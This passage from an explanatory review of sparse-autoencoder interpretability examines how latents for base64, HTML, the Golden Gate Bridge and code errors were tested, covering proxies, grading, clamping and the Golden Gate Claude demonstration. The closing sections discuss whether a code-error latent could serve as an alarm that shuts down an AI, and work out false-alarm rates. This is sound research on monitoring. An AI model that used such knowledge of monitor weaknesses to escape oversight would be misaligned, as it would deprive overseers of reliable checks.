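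The dictionary has a separate latent, A/1/3817, that predicts hexadecimal strings. The base64 proxy also counts these strings, so the base64 latent's correlation with it falls when the latent correctly doesn't fire on them. Bricken and colleagues believe that this breadth explains most of the low score, but they don't report how many of the proxy's tokens are really base64. A perfect base64 latent would score 0.38 only if about 14% (0.38²) of the proxy's tokens were base64. The proxy's breadth probably explains much of the low score, but the latent also misses some base64 tokens.

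A proxy that is too broad can also hide a fault, because any hexadecimal string that activated the base64 latent would count as a success. The strict DNA proxy instead made the DNA latent look less specific than it was. The case that the base64 latent is specific therefore depends on both the proxy and the random examples the team published for each activation level.

The base64 latent's logit weights separate less cleanly than the Arabic latent's. A distinct group of tokens typical of base64 has high weights, but the weights change gradually between this group and the mass around zero. Few Arabic tokens occur outside Arabic script, whereas almost any short run of English letters can occur in base64. For example, "fr" could be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. Bricken and colleagues argue that the model should raise such a token only modestly, since it may already be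 fairly likely for other reasons.

Replication is stronger for base64 than for the other latents. The same group had earlier found a base64 neuron in models with somewhat different training data and a different architecture, one designed to give each neuron a single meaning. Base64 latents appeared so reliably in their dictionaries that the team used them as a quick check that a training run had worked.

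### How one base64 latent became three

The smallest dictionary on the same model, A/0, has 512 latents, and only one, A/0/45, is for base64. It seems to activate on every token of a base64 string. A/1, with 4,096 latents, has three base64 latents that together cover roughly the same tokens, and A/2, with 16,384, has many more. This is latent splitting, and base64 is a useful example because the team worked out how the resulting latents differ.

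A/1/2357, the latent in the table, fires mostly on letters, and A/1/2364 fires mostly on single digits. They predict nearly the same next tokens, but the digit latent gives much lower weights to digits. thebasepoint (2023), by one of the paper's authors, describes the two sets of logit weights as highly correlated, with ten exceptions.

The reason is that the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so the string Bq89mp becomes Bq, 89, mp and never Bq, 8, 9, mp. After a token that is just the digit 8, the next token therefore can't be a 9. The model can use this fact even if the string is random. If single digits would otherwise get 5% of the probability, ruling them out multiplies the probability of every other token by 1/0.95. The gain is small, but it recurs throughout the base64 in the training data.

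The third latent, A/1/1544, fired on some base64 strings and not others, with no obvious rule. The clue was its strong response to the token `ICAgICAg`, which Brian Chen, a member of the team, recognised as encoded spaces. The conversion for three spaces goes as follows:

```
three spaces as bytes:   00100000  00100000  00100000
the same bits in sixes:  001000  000010  000000  100000
as numbers:              8       2       0       32
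as base64 characters:    I       C       A       g
```

In base64, six spaces become `ICAgICAg`. This suggested that the latent responds to base64 that encodes ASCII text (plain English letters, digits and punctuation) rather than images or other binary data. Chen ran the latent's examples through a decoder, and according to thebasepoint, every one decoded cleanly into plain text, usually snippets of code. The paper reports that the top examples of A/1/1544 contain stretches that decode as ASCII, while none of the top examples of the other two latents do.

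Base64 decodes in groups of four characters, and a snippet may start in the middle of a group, so the team chose the stretch that decoded to the most printable characters. This choice makes a chance match more likely, but not by enough to matter for long stretches. About 100 of the 256 possible bytes are printable, counting tabs and line breaks. A random 24-character string encodes 18 bytes, and the chance that all of them are printable is about 0.39¹⁸, or 1 in 20 million. The other two latents also serve as a control, since the same procedure found no text in their examples.

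The one-layer model doesn't need to decode anything to make this distinction, because a latent could pick up regularities in the characters alone. Every ASCII byte starts with a zero bit, so the first character in each group of four must be a capital letter or one of a to f. Base64 that encodes code also repeats pieces such as `ICAg`. Still, there is less evidence for A/1/1544 than for A/1/2357, because the team published no proxy correlation for it and no estimate of how much ASCII-encoding base64 it misses.

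The three latents have similar decoder directions, as one would expect from latents that predict similar tokens. Their encoder rows are also similar, but less so, which Bricken and colleagues interpret as a way for the encoder to distinguish the three cases.

Other splits have no such neat explanation. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studied a task in which a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". One relevant attribute is which of the two names comes first. The paper reports that autoencoders trained on this task split that yes-or-no attribute into ten or more latents with no clear meaning, each active on a small and mostly separate set of sentences. The same kind of split appeared above chance level with different random seeds and different training data, so overfitting to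 one run can't be the whole cause. The paper also reproduced the effect in a toy model, where it can occur at any strength of the L1 penalty and with unlimited data. A researcher who looked for a hidden rule behind one of these latents might not find one, even after a long search.

It is possible to detect a split without understanding it. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained classifiers to recognise the first letter of a word from only the best k latents in a dictionary for one of Google's Gemma models. For words beginning with L, the classifier improved sharply when it could use two latents instead of one, which indicates that two latents share the letter. For N, the second latent made little difference. The same test on A/1 would presumably show base64 classification improving as k rises to three. It would not show what the three latents distinguish, and gaps can also come from absorption.

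### Proxy, latent or label

A low correlation can mean that the proxy is wrong, that the latent is impure or incomplete, or that the label describes something the latent doesn't do. Bricken and colleagues told these cases apart mainly by reading the tokens on which the latent and proxy disagreed and checking which other latents were active there.

For DNA, the disputed tokens turned out to be DNA, so the proxy was wrong. For base64, some of the disputed tokens were hexadecimal, which the proxy also got wrong, and others were single digits, which a sister latent covered. The label for A/1/2357 should therefore be narrowed to base64 tokens other than single digits. For Hebrew, the latent fired weakly on other scripts, which counts against the latent itself. If the tokens that a latent misses follow a rule and another latent fires on them, the dictionary as a whole may still represent the concept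 well. If they follow no rule, or if the latent's false positives are unrelated to each other, the stated interpretation is more doubtful.

Labels are a bigger risk outside these hand-picked cases because a language model usually writes them. For example, Neuronpedia lists two automatic labels for one latent in GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "Hebrew text", and GPT-4o mini wrote "characters or symbols from non-Latin scripts, particularly Arabic letters". If the second label is more accurate, the latent would score poorly against a Hebrew proxy even though neither the latent nor the proxy is flawed. Scoring the latent against Hebrew and Arabic separately would show which label fits better.

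The word "base64" is ambiguous in the same way. A latent in a dictionary for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is labeled ["references to base64 encoding"] on Neuronpedia, which suggests that it responds to mentions of the format. The proxy for base64 strings would give such a latent a very low score even if the label were accurate. Another latent on Neuronpedia has a label that describes long runs of base64-style characters, such as the encoded part of a cryptographic key file. Its activations would probably agree with the proxy, but the tokens it raises most include "htmlentities" and "freezes", with weights of at most 0.07, so it fails the logit-weight check by the standard that the one-layer latents met. This is weak evidence against it, because logit weights capture only part of a latent's effect in a deeper model.

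A high score can also mislead. Bricken and colleagues applied automated interpretation to the latents from their shuffled model, and the median score was higher than for the latents in A/1. The shuffled model has more single-token latents, and a label such as "the word 'file'" predicts such a latent's activations almost perfectly. Aitchison (2025) reports a similar problem across many sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Autoencoders trained on randomly initialised models often got automated scores similar to those from trained models. An accurate label shows that a latent's activations are predictable, but the text alone can be enough to make them so. The logit-weight test did separate Bricken and colleagues' trained model from the shuffled one, since scores for the shuffled model stayed close to chance.

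### The HTML loop

The HTML latents have no proxy score. Bricken and colleagues examined them as a system in which one latent's output leads to the next one's activation. The simplest such system has a single latent. For example, the base64 latent in A/0 makes tokens such as Qg and zA more likely, and it fires again if the model produces one of them. Two latents can together produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, with one active on the capitalised words and the other on the underscores.

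HTML, the language of web pages, marks up text with tags such as `<div>`. Four latents in A/0 form a loop that can write them:

| Latent | Active on | Raises |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/20 | `<`, which opens a tag | Tag names, such as div |
| A/0/0 | Tag names | `>`, which closes the tag |
| A/0/30 | `>` | Line breaks and other whitespace |
| A/0/494 | Whitespace | `<`, which opens a new tag |

After the model produces `<`, A/0/20 fires and makes "div" more likely. If the model outputs "div", A/0/0 fires and makes `>` more likely. The `>` then activates A/0/30, which makes whitespace more likely. After a line break and some tabs, A/0/494 makes `<` more likely, and the loop starts again. The result is typically a `<div>` tag followed by an indented `<span>` on the next line.

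Bricken and colleagues compare this to a finite state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states by fixed rules. The latents are connected through the generated text, not by a signal from A/0/20 to A/0/0 inside the model, and training didn't teach them to work together. Each learned to predict what usually follows in real web pages, and the regular order of HTML connects them once the model processes its own output.

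The evidence for the loop is what each latent fires on and which tokens it makes more likely. The team published no proxy correlation, matching neuron or counterpart in transformer B for these four latents. A search for a matching neuron would matter more here than in A/1, because A/0 has exactly as many latents as the MLP layer has neurons. The team also reported no test of the loop as a whole. One such test would be to ablate A/0/30 while the model writes a web page and see whether line breaks after tags become rarer. They might not, since the attention layer and the path that bypasses the MLP layer can also predict what follows a `>`.

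The loop also covers only the simplest HTML. Many tags contain attributes, such as the `href` that gives a link its destination, and the four latents don't account for what happens after the model writes one. Bricken and colleagues point out this gap and add that the corresponding system in A/1 is much more complex.

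## How was the Golden Gate Bridge latent examined?

The earlier latents came from a one-layer model, and a computer could recognise their contexts from the characters alone. Latent 34M/31164353 comes from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet and responds to descriptions of and references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues studied it alongside latents for brain sciences (34M/9493533), transit infrastructure (1M/3) and popular tourist attractions (1M/887839). They chose these four because the interpretations looked straightforward, and they say the four aren't representative of the dictionaries as a whole.

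For each of the four latents, the team tried to show only that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active, and that changing the latent's activation changes the model's behaviour to match. The table compares the work on the bridge latent with the five checks on the Arabic latent.

| Check | Arabic latent, A/1/3450 | Bridge latent, 34M/31164353 |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Proxy computed from characters | Claude 3 Opus graded active tokens |
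| Sensitivity | Correlation with the proxy over 40 million tokens | One Wikipedia sentence in each of several languages |
| Downstream effects | Logit weights, ablation, clamping | Clamping |
| Matching neuron | Search for this latent's closest neuron | Search for a random sample of latents from the 1M dictionary |
| Second model | Counterpart in transformer B | No search |

### Grades instead of a proxy

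For the bridge, the nearest equivalent of the Arabic proxy would be a search for its name, but that would miss a sentence such as "It opened in 1937 and links San Francisco to Marin County", as well as the bridge's Chinese name, 金門大橋. Templeton and colleagues say the older method does not carry over to abstract concepts, so they asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family as Sonnet, to read the text and grade how well the label fitted it. The examples in this table are invented, with the active token in italics.

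| Grade | Meaning | Example for the label "Golden Gate Bridge" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the active text | "We cycled over the Golden Gate *Bridge*" |
| 2 | The label fits the active text only loosely, or fits text near it | "We saw the Golden Gate Bridge from the *ferry*" |
| 1 | The label fits the passage but not the text near the active token, or the relation is vague | A travel diary opens with the bridge, and the active token is in a later line about *breakfast* |
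| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage | A recipe for onion *soup* |

The team defined a grade of 0 as irrelevance relative to ordinary internet text, presumably so that a passage would not score higher for something most web pages share. Opus graded about 1,000 activations of each latent, drawn from the dictionary's training data, and the researchers checked some of the grades by hand.

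All the strong activations of the four latents fitted the proposed labels well. The bridge latent's strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge, in texts including travel advice, a remark that another bridge is often compared to it, and what looks like film dialogue. The grades fell at weaker activations for all four latents, and the bridge latent also responded to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues plotted the grades at each activation level but did not combine them into one overall share, so there is no figure to compare with the Arabic latent's 81%.

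The overall share of active tokens that fit the label cleanly could be low even if nearly all the strongly active ones do. For example, if 98% of 300 strongly active tokens scored 3 but only 10% of 700 weakly active tokens did, about 36% of all active tokens would fit cleanly. As with the Arabic latent, the team is not very concerned about weak activations, because strong ones matter most to the model's behaviour. It adds that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

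### Why weak activations fit the label less well

Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes without choosing among them. Two of these, that the model is unsure and that the dictionary is imperfect, also came up for the Arabic latent. The bridge latent may also respond fully to central cases and weakly to related ones, such as other San Francisco landmarks. Overlapping directions may interfere with each other, so that Sonnet itself can't activate the bridge direction on exactly the right text. Or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows mostly at low activations.

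These causes would produce different weak activations. If activation measured confidence, weak activations should appear on ambiguous text, such as a story that mentions "the bridge" without naming a city. A faulty dictionary or interference should produce at least some weak activations on text with no connection to the bridge. The landmarks and monuments in the published account fit better with a latent that also responds to related ideas, or with a label that is too narrow. But the account doesn't include counts of each kind of weak activation.

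"Related" can also be read loosely. The transit latent responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, and it activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The team takes this as a sign that weak activations keep some connection to the label. A through-hole is a way through something, so there is a connection, but a reader who accepts one this loose will seldom find an activation that doesn't fit.

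The grading also doesn't penalize a broader label. If someone renamed the bridge latent "San Francisco and famous landmarks", many of its weak activations would move up to a 3, and the strong ones would stay at 3. A sensitivity test would penalize the broader label, because most text about San Francisco and its landmarks presumably leaves this latent at or near zero.

### Sensitivity in several languages

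Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously at scale. Doing so requires a fair sample of text about the concept, and they know of no unbiased way to generate one. If a language model wrote a hundred passages about the bridge, most would probably name it and mention San Francisco, and those are the easy cases. Sampling real text avoids this bias, but if one token in a million concerned the bridge, a judge would have to read 100 million tokens to find 100 cases. The team adds that a latent may stand for something narrower than its label and would then fail on text chosen to fit the label. They say this problem gets worse as concepts become more abstract.

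"Scaling Monosemanticity" ran a basic check on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in various languages, with any English in parentheses removed. The bridge latent fired strongly on every sentence and had the highest average activation of any latent. The published examples are in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. Some spell out the sound of "Golden Gate" in another script, and others translate it, as the Russian "мост золотые ворота" does. The latent therefore can't depend on the English letters or on the sound of the name.

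However, the check uses only one sentence per language, and each sentence opens with the bridge's name and then says what it is. It can't show how the latent behaves on passing mentions, descriptions that leave out the name, or sentences that call it only "the bridge". It also includes no count of misses, so it gives no estimate of the latent's sensitivity to compare with the Arabic latent's, which is roughly two thirds.

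The Wikipedia sentences also differ in language, wording and script at once. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, isolated the effect of script using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A sentence has the same meaning and wording in both scripts, but the two versions share no tokens in the Gemma models that Karne tested. They still activated highly overlapping sets of latents. This makes the multilingual result for the bridge less surprising, although overlap between sets doesn't guarantee that any particular latent fires equally well in both scripts.

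### Photographs of the bridge

Claude 3 Sonnet can process images, and the bridge latent activates on pictures of the bridge even though the dictionaries were trained only on text. Some latents fired strongly on many images regardless of content, so to find the latents for a particular image, the team discarded every latent that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Among those left, the bridge latent was the most active on an image of the bridge. Two latents for places and things in San Francisco, including its phone numbers, ranked next, followed by one for landmarks and nature trails.

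The latent's response to images is better evidence than more text examples would have been, because a photograph contains none of the dataset's wording. The latent's direction must therefore correspond to something that Sonnet computes from both text and images. However, the image examples are hand-picked, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. They show that the latent can respond to pictures of the bridge, but not how often it does or how often it responds to pictures of other bridges.

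### Neighbouring latents and the split of San Francisco

The team also looked at the latents whose directions are closest to the bridge latent's, measured by cosine similarity. Distance between directions roughly matches how different the concepts are. Latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, are nearby. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County are somewhat further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye and the Médoc wine region in France, are further still.

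The same geometry can produce weak activations. Suppose the directions for Alcatraz and the bridge have a cosine similarity of 0.4, the bridge latent's encoder row equals the bridge direction, and its offset is −3. If a passage contains Alcatraz at strength 10 and doesn't mention the bridge, the bridge latent has a weighted sum of 4 and an activation of 1. A passage about the bridge at the same strength gives an activation of 7. The weak activation could be described as interference between overlapping directions or as a response to a related landmark, and these explanations are hard to tell apart when related concepts have similar directions.

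The neighbourhood also contains a clear case of latent splitting. The 1M dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the 4M has two, and the 34M has eleven more specific ones. Larger dictionaries can also add latents for concepts that smaller ones miss. The 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents in this neighbourhood, but the team found nothing corresponding to them in the 1M dictionary, even among its nearest latents.

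Whether the single San Francisco latent has one meaning therefore depends on how detailed a description one wants. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) proposes two criteria for a single meaning. The unit must correspond to one variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By these criteria, the San Francisco latent could pass for someone who wants to know which city a text is about and fail for someone who wants to know which part of the city. Other common criteria either provide inconclusive evidence or describe what is merely convenient for human readers. The bridge latent's grades and its response to the Wikipedia sentences would be evidence for a single meaning, but they can't prove it.

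### Clamping to ten times the maximum

Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge latent at every token to ten times the highest activation they had seen in the dictionary's training data, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The label could easily have failed this test. They had based it only on text that activates the latent, but they ran the test on text where the latent was inactive. That text was also in the question-and-answer format of ordinary chats with Sonnet, which the dictionary's training data did not include.

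Clamping is a coarse test, however. When the team clamped the transit latent to five times its maximum, the model also mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Output about bridges is consistent with several labels for a latent. Clamping a latent for the city's landmarks might also make the model claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, but the team reports no such comparison.

The researchers typically had to clamp latents beyond their observed range, as with the factor of ten here, to get interesting results. They suspect that this is because they changed one latent at a time, whereas in ordinary text several related latents are active together. On the last token of "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the bridge latent is the most active, and the next four are for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases that contain "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular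 bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Clamping only the bridge latent has to make up for the absence of the other four. At around 100 times the maximum, however, the model usually produces nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

### The public demonstration

Two days after the paper came out, Anthropic let anyone chat with the altered model. TestingCatalog's *Introducing Golden Gate Claude* reproduces the company's announcement, dated 23 May 2024. Visitors to claude.ai could click a bridge logo to talk to the model, which stayed online for 24 hours. In the examples in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Willison describes asking for pet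 pelican names and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion. A recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included an instruction to pour the chocolate over the "bridge/brick combination".

The demonstration let thousands of strangers ask whatever they liked, an open test that few interpretability results have had. According to Anthropic, the bridge came up in the replies to most queries, which shows that the effect did not depend on a few prompts the researchers had chosen.

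The public demonstration was not a controlled experiment. Nobody published a count of how often the bridge appeared, and people probably shared the funniest replies. Visitors also had no model with a different latent clamped for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the effect was particular to this latent. The demonstration provides no evidence about the latent's specificity or sensitivity, because a clamped latent has the same activation whatever the text is.

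Anthropic describes the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations and contrasts it with fine-tuning and with an added instruction to play a part. That is a fair description of the method, which changes one latent and leaves the model's weights and prompt alone. The results were less precise, since someone who wanted a pretzel recipe got a worse one, which means that clamping the latent also damaged an ability unrelated to bridges.

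David Louapre of Hugging Face later tried to reproduce the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, in *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025). He used a latent that clearly responds to mentions of the Eiffel Tower, with a highest recorded activation of 4.77. He first added the latent's direction to the model's activations at different strengths. When asked "Who are you?", the model pretended to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. But when he asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 led to a clear mention of the tower. Strengths above 20, about four times the latent's highest recorded activation, almost always produced gibberish.

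Louapre could not explain why Anthropic was able to steer at much higher multiples of the latent's maximum. Such multiples may not compare well across dictionaries. He found that the best strength is roughly half the size of the layer's typical activation. If a latent's maximum were 5% of that size, clamping it to ten times the maximum would give the best strength, but if the maximum were 50%, the same multiple would be ten times too strong. The published account of the bridge latent doesn't give the figures needed to check this. Louapre also found that steering several Eiffel Tower latents together was only marginally better than steering one. This is some evidence against the idea that a single latent needs extreme values because the latents normally active with it are missing, although he combined latents for the same landmark, not the varied set that is active on "The Golden Gate Bridge".

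Louapre had a language model grade answers for whether they mentioned the Eiffel Tower, followed the instruction and read fluently. Even the improved steering method did worse than a system prompt that told the model to mention the tower in every answer. So it is easy to make a model keep talking about a landmark without knowing anything about its internals. The behaviour is evidence about the latent only because the team had already labelled the latent from a different source, the text that activates it.

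### Logit weights, ablation, neurons and a second model

The remaining checks from the Arabic protocol are missing for the bridge latent or apply to it only indirectly. The logit-weight check is the easiest to do without, because the latent comes from the middle of Sonnet and many layers follow it. Logit weights can reveal little at that depth. For example, the tokens that Louapre's Eiffel Tower latent, in layer 15 of 32, raises most include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", with weights of at most 0.07. Yet its top examples are unambiguous, and steering with it produced talk of the tower. Requiring the logit-weight check would have meant rejecting a latent that seems to be correctly labelled.

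A more serious gap is that Templeton and colleagues report no ablation of this latent, though they ablated others in the same paper. The experiment would set the bridge latent to zero on passages about the bridge and measure whether the model became worse at predicting words such as "Francisco" or "suspension". The effect might be small, since the other four latents that fire on "The Golden Gate Bridge" would stay active, but without the experiment there is no direct evidence that the latent has any effect at its natural strength. Clamping can't provide that evidence, and whether it can prove that a model uses a latent at all is disputed.

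To look for matching neurons, the team compared latents with the neurons in all earlier layers, because the residual stream has, to a first approximation, no neurons of its own and sums the outputs of those layers. For 82% of a random subset of latents from the 1M dictionary, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers also inspected random pairs by hand and found almost no resemblance in meaning between a latent and its closest neuron. These results make it unlikely that dictionaries mostly copy neurons. The bridge latent was not in the sample because it belongs to the 34M dictionary. Since 18% of the sampled latents had a closer match, the bridge latent might have one too.

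The study also had no second model to compare, as Bricken and colleagues had with transformer B. They could train their one-layer model twice, but a second Sonnet with a different random start would have cost as much as the first. The three dictionaries can't fill this gap, because they all describe the same model. The photographs partly fill it, because they rule out a pattern that exists only in text, but they can't show that another model trained in the same way would represent the bridge along a single direction.

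## Does the code-error latent detect errors in code?

Templeton and colleagues turned to code because it allows precise statements about correctness and types. Anyone can run a program and see whether it crashes, whereas deciding how closely a passage concerns the Golden Gate Bridge takes judgement. They examined two latents from the 1M dictionary, one for errors in code (1M/1013764) and one for functions that add (1M/697189). They report no grades for either on the 0–3 rubric they used for the bridge latent. Instead, they wrote short programs, many of which could rule out an alternative label.

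### From a misspelt variable to errors in general

The investigation began with a Python function that should add two numbers, `left` and `right`, but returns `left + rihgt`. The latent starts firing at the misspelling and stays active almost continuously afterwards. Several labels would fit this behavior, and the team tested them in turn.

| Candidate label | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in Python | The same misspelling in C and in Scheme | Fires |
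| Typos anywhere | A request in English for simpler walking directions, with "turn rihgt" | Doesn't fire |
| Typos in code | The division `1 / 0`, and a call asking a function to print "hello" −1 times | Fires on both |

The C and Scheme result was not obvious in advance, because latents for Python syntax in these dictionaries carried over somewhat to related languages such as Java but not to distant ones such as Haskell. Scheme looks little like Python, and the faulty sum is written in it as `(+ left rihgt)`. The team suspected that more abstract latents would span more languages, but the code-error latent was the only example they had found.

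The English test is weaker evidence because it uses a single passage and rules out only a response to typos. The team doesn't report testing false statements in prose, such as "two plus two is five", to see whether the latent responds to other mistakes outside code.

The researchers then looked through the dataset examples that activate the latent and found seven kinds of error:

- array overflow, where a program reads or writes past the end of a list
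- asserting something provably false, such as `1==2`
- calling a function with a string where it needs an integer
- dividing by zero
- adding a string to an integer
- writing to a null pointer, an address that points to nothing
- exiting with a nonzero error code, which is how a program reports that it failed

*Scaling Monosemanticity* concludes that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code. It acknowledges that it hasn't shown that the latent covers all of them, and suggests that many other latents probably represent different kinds of error. So if this latent doesn't activate on a program, that is only weak evidence that the program is free of errors.

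"Code that is going to fail visibly" also fits some of the examples at least as well as "code with a mistake in it". A script that ends with `exit 1` may be working as its author intended, and several of the published top examples demonstrate failure deliberately, with names like `thisFunctionCrashes`, `notAValidPythonModule` and `hahahaICrash`. The call with −1 is weak evidence against the "fail visibly" label, since Python would print nothing and raise no error.

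A silent mistake would separate the two labels better. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A language model was asked to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, but it wrote a program that goes through the odd positions instead. The program runs without raising an error and returns the wrong answer. The published tests of the code-error latent include no mistakes of this kind, which are the ones a reviewer would most like help with.

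### Clamping the latent up and down

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the latent affects the model's output by clamping it in three experiments, all with an addition function in a Python session.

Setting the latent to three times its highest observed activation made the model invent an error in correct code. After the call `add(1, 2)`, the model produced a traceback (Python's report of where a program failed) that ended with a false error saying that `+` does not work on two integers. The traceback included a plausible file path containing a real person's name, which the team redacted.

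They then ran the opposite test, clamping the latent to −5 times its maximum on the misspelt function. Without clamping, the model correctly predicted the error message that `rihgt` is not defined. With clamping, it predicted 3, the answer the correct code would have given.

The last experiment added `>>>` to the end of the same prompt, which in a Python session means that the user is about to type a new line. With the latent again set to −5 times its maximum, the model rewrote the function with `right` spelt correctly and called it again. The team calls this result delicate because it depends on the details of the prompt, but still thinks it points to "a deep connection" between the latent and the model's understanding of bugs.

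The invented traceback and the missing one fit both "this code has an error" and "an error message comes next", since clamping either kind of latent high would cause tracebacks and clamping it low would suppress them. The rewritten function is harder to explain with the second label, because the model changed the code and not just its prediction of the output. But the unclamped output published next to the rewrite is the traceback that followed the original prompt, which lacked the extra `>>>`. Without the unclamped model's response to the prompt with `>>>`, we can't tell how much of the repair came from the latent. A person who has just mistyped a function might well retype it on the next line, and a model trained on such sessions could imitate that.

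Clamping the latent to −5 times its maximum also does much more than switch it off, since its activation is never below zero in normal use. If its maximum were 10 and its activation on the misspelling were 6, setting it to zero would subtract 6 units of its direction, while this clamp would subtract 56. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the latent contributes at its ordinary strength.

One repaired function also doesn't show how often such repairs work. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) measured the repair rate for a different latent in a much smaller model, Google's Gemma-2-2b. Tahimic and Cheng picked the latent because it fired more often before correct solutions than before incorrect ones, and they added its direction while the model solved short Python problems. This fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs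 and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. The unaltered model solved 29.9% of the problems, so out of 1,000 programs, steering would fix about 28 and break about 44.

### The objection about false positives

The tests above mostly check whether the latent fires when there is an error. An error detector must also stay inactive when there is no error, and the only direct evidence that this latent does so comes from the English passage and the code before each mistake.

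*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this problem shortly after the paper came out. Its author especially liked the code-error latent, but objected to naming latents after their strongest examples. The post argues that such a name could be good enough for clamping a latent to ten times its maximum, but not for shutting down an AI whenever its code-error latent fires too often, because the latent "fires on many things that aren't code error". A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors.

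The post offers no data on the code-error latent, so its evidence comes from the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The post's author read the published plot for that latent by eye and estimated that fewer than 10% of its activations were strong enough for the label to fit. At the median activation, Claude 3 Opus had graded the text as irrelevant to the bridge. The grades fell at weak activations for all four latents that Opus graded, so the code-error latent would probably behave similarly, but nobody outside Anthropic could say how far its specificity falls.

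A commenter who had worked with the post's author agreed that the examples that activate a latent most strongly don't define it. But, like Templeton and colleagues, the commenter thought that strong activations matter most to the model's output, and suggested weighting each activation by its size, as in the expected value plot for the Arabic latent. This weighting doesn't help someone who wants to use either latent as an alarm.

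The same commenter pointed out that weak activations can't be ignored either. If the latent tracks errors only when strongly active and serves other computations when weakly active, ablating it would damage those computations. Errors might also appear as weak activations in several other latents, which nobody would notice by watching this one. The commenter cited the paper as evidence against that possibility, saying that ablating the latent made the model predict error-free output. But the published experiment clamped the latent to −5 times its maximum instead of ablating it. A push that large could overwhelm whatever the other latents contribute, so the experiment can't show that they contribute nothing.

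In reply, the post's author suggested treating the latent as off when its activation is below about 50% of its maximum. In the post, the author had also asked Anthropic to publish how often latents exceed each fraction of their maximum activation.

### What a count would have to show

Three quantities determine whether the latent would work as an alarm at a given threshold. They are the share of tokens that are errors (r), the latent's sensitivity (s), and its false-alarm rate (f), which is the share of error-free tokens on which it fires anyway. Bayes' rule then gives

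```
specificity = r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f)
```

The team published none of the three for this latent, so the following table uses assumed values to show how they interact. It assumes that the latent fires at all on 90% of error tokens and 1% of other tokens, and exceeds half its maximum activation on 50% of error tokens and 0.005% of others. Each row is for a million tokens of code.

| Assumed error tokens | Threshold | True alarms | False alarms | Specificity |
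|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Any activation | 900 | about 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000 | Half the maximum | 500 | about 50 | 91% |
| 10 | Any activation | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | Half the maximum | 5 | about 50 | 9% |

With 1,000 errors per million tokens, the post's objection is correct at the low threshold and wrong at the high one. With 10 errors per million, it is correct at both. The latent is the same in every row, so neither the objection nor the defence is right in general. The error rates of a student's homework and a mature library could be at opposite ends of this table.

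For 90% specificity when one token in 1,000 is an error, the latent must fire about 9,000 times as often on error tokens as on other tokens. In a test set with equal numbers of both, a ratio of 9 is enough. Showing with reasonable confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.005% requires about 60,000 error-free tokens with no false alarms, and preferably more because neighbouring tokens are not independent. The hand-written programs contain far fewer error-free tokens than that.

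The statistic that the post requested, the share of tokens on which the latent fires, would take less work to compute because nobody has to judge which tokens are errors. The latent's specificity, meaning the share of its firings that are on errors, can't exceed the error rate divided by the firing rate. If the latent passed half its maximum on one token in 20, and one token in 1,000 were an error, at most 2% of those firings could be on errors. A high firing rate could therefore rule out the latent as an error detector, but a low rate would not show that its firings are on errors.

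Confirming that the latent detects errors requires code with labelled errors. Ribeiro and colleagues made some by applying small edits to correct programs, such as changing `+` to `−` or `==` to `!=`. They were looking for a single direction for correctness, not a latent, and found it by contrasting a model's activations on correct and incorrect programs. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, a direction found from these edited pairs separated such pairs with high accuracy, but that accuracy did not carry over to ranking programs that models had written. The `rihgt` tests are also artificial edits, so a good count for the code-error latent should include mistakes that programmers or models made on their own.

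One of the latents that Tahimic and Cheng studied predicts, at the last token before the model starts its answer, that the answer will be wrong. This is a forecast rather than detection of errors in existing code, but the same arithmetic applies. They report a specificity of 70.3%, a sensitivity of 98.5% and an F1 score of 0.821, which is twice the product of specificity and sensitivity divided by their sum. Without a base rate, they call the detection reliable and suggest using the latent as an error alarm.

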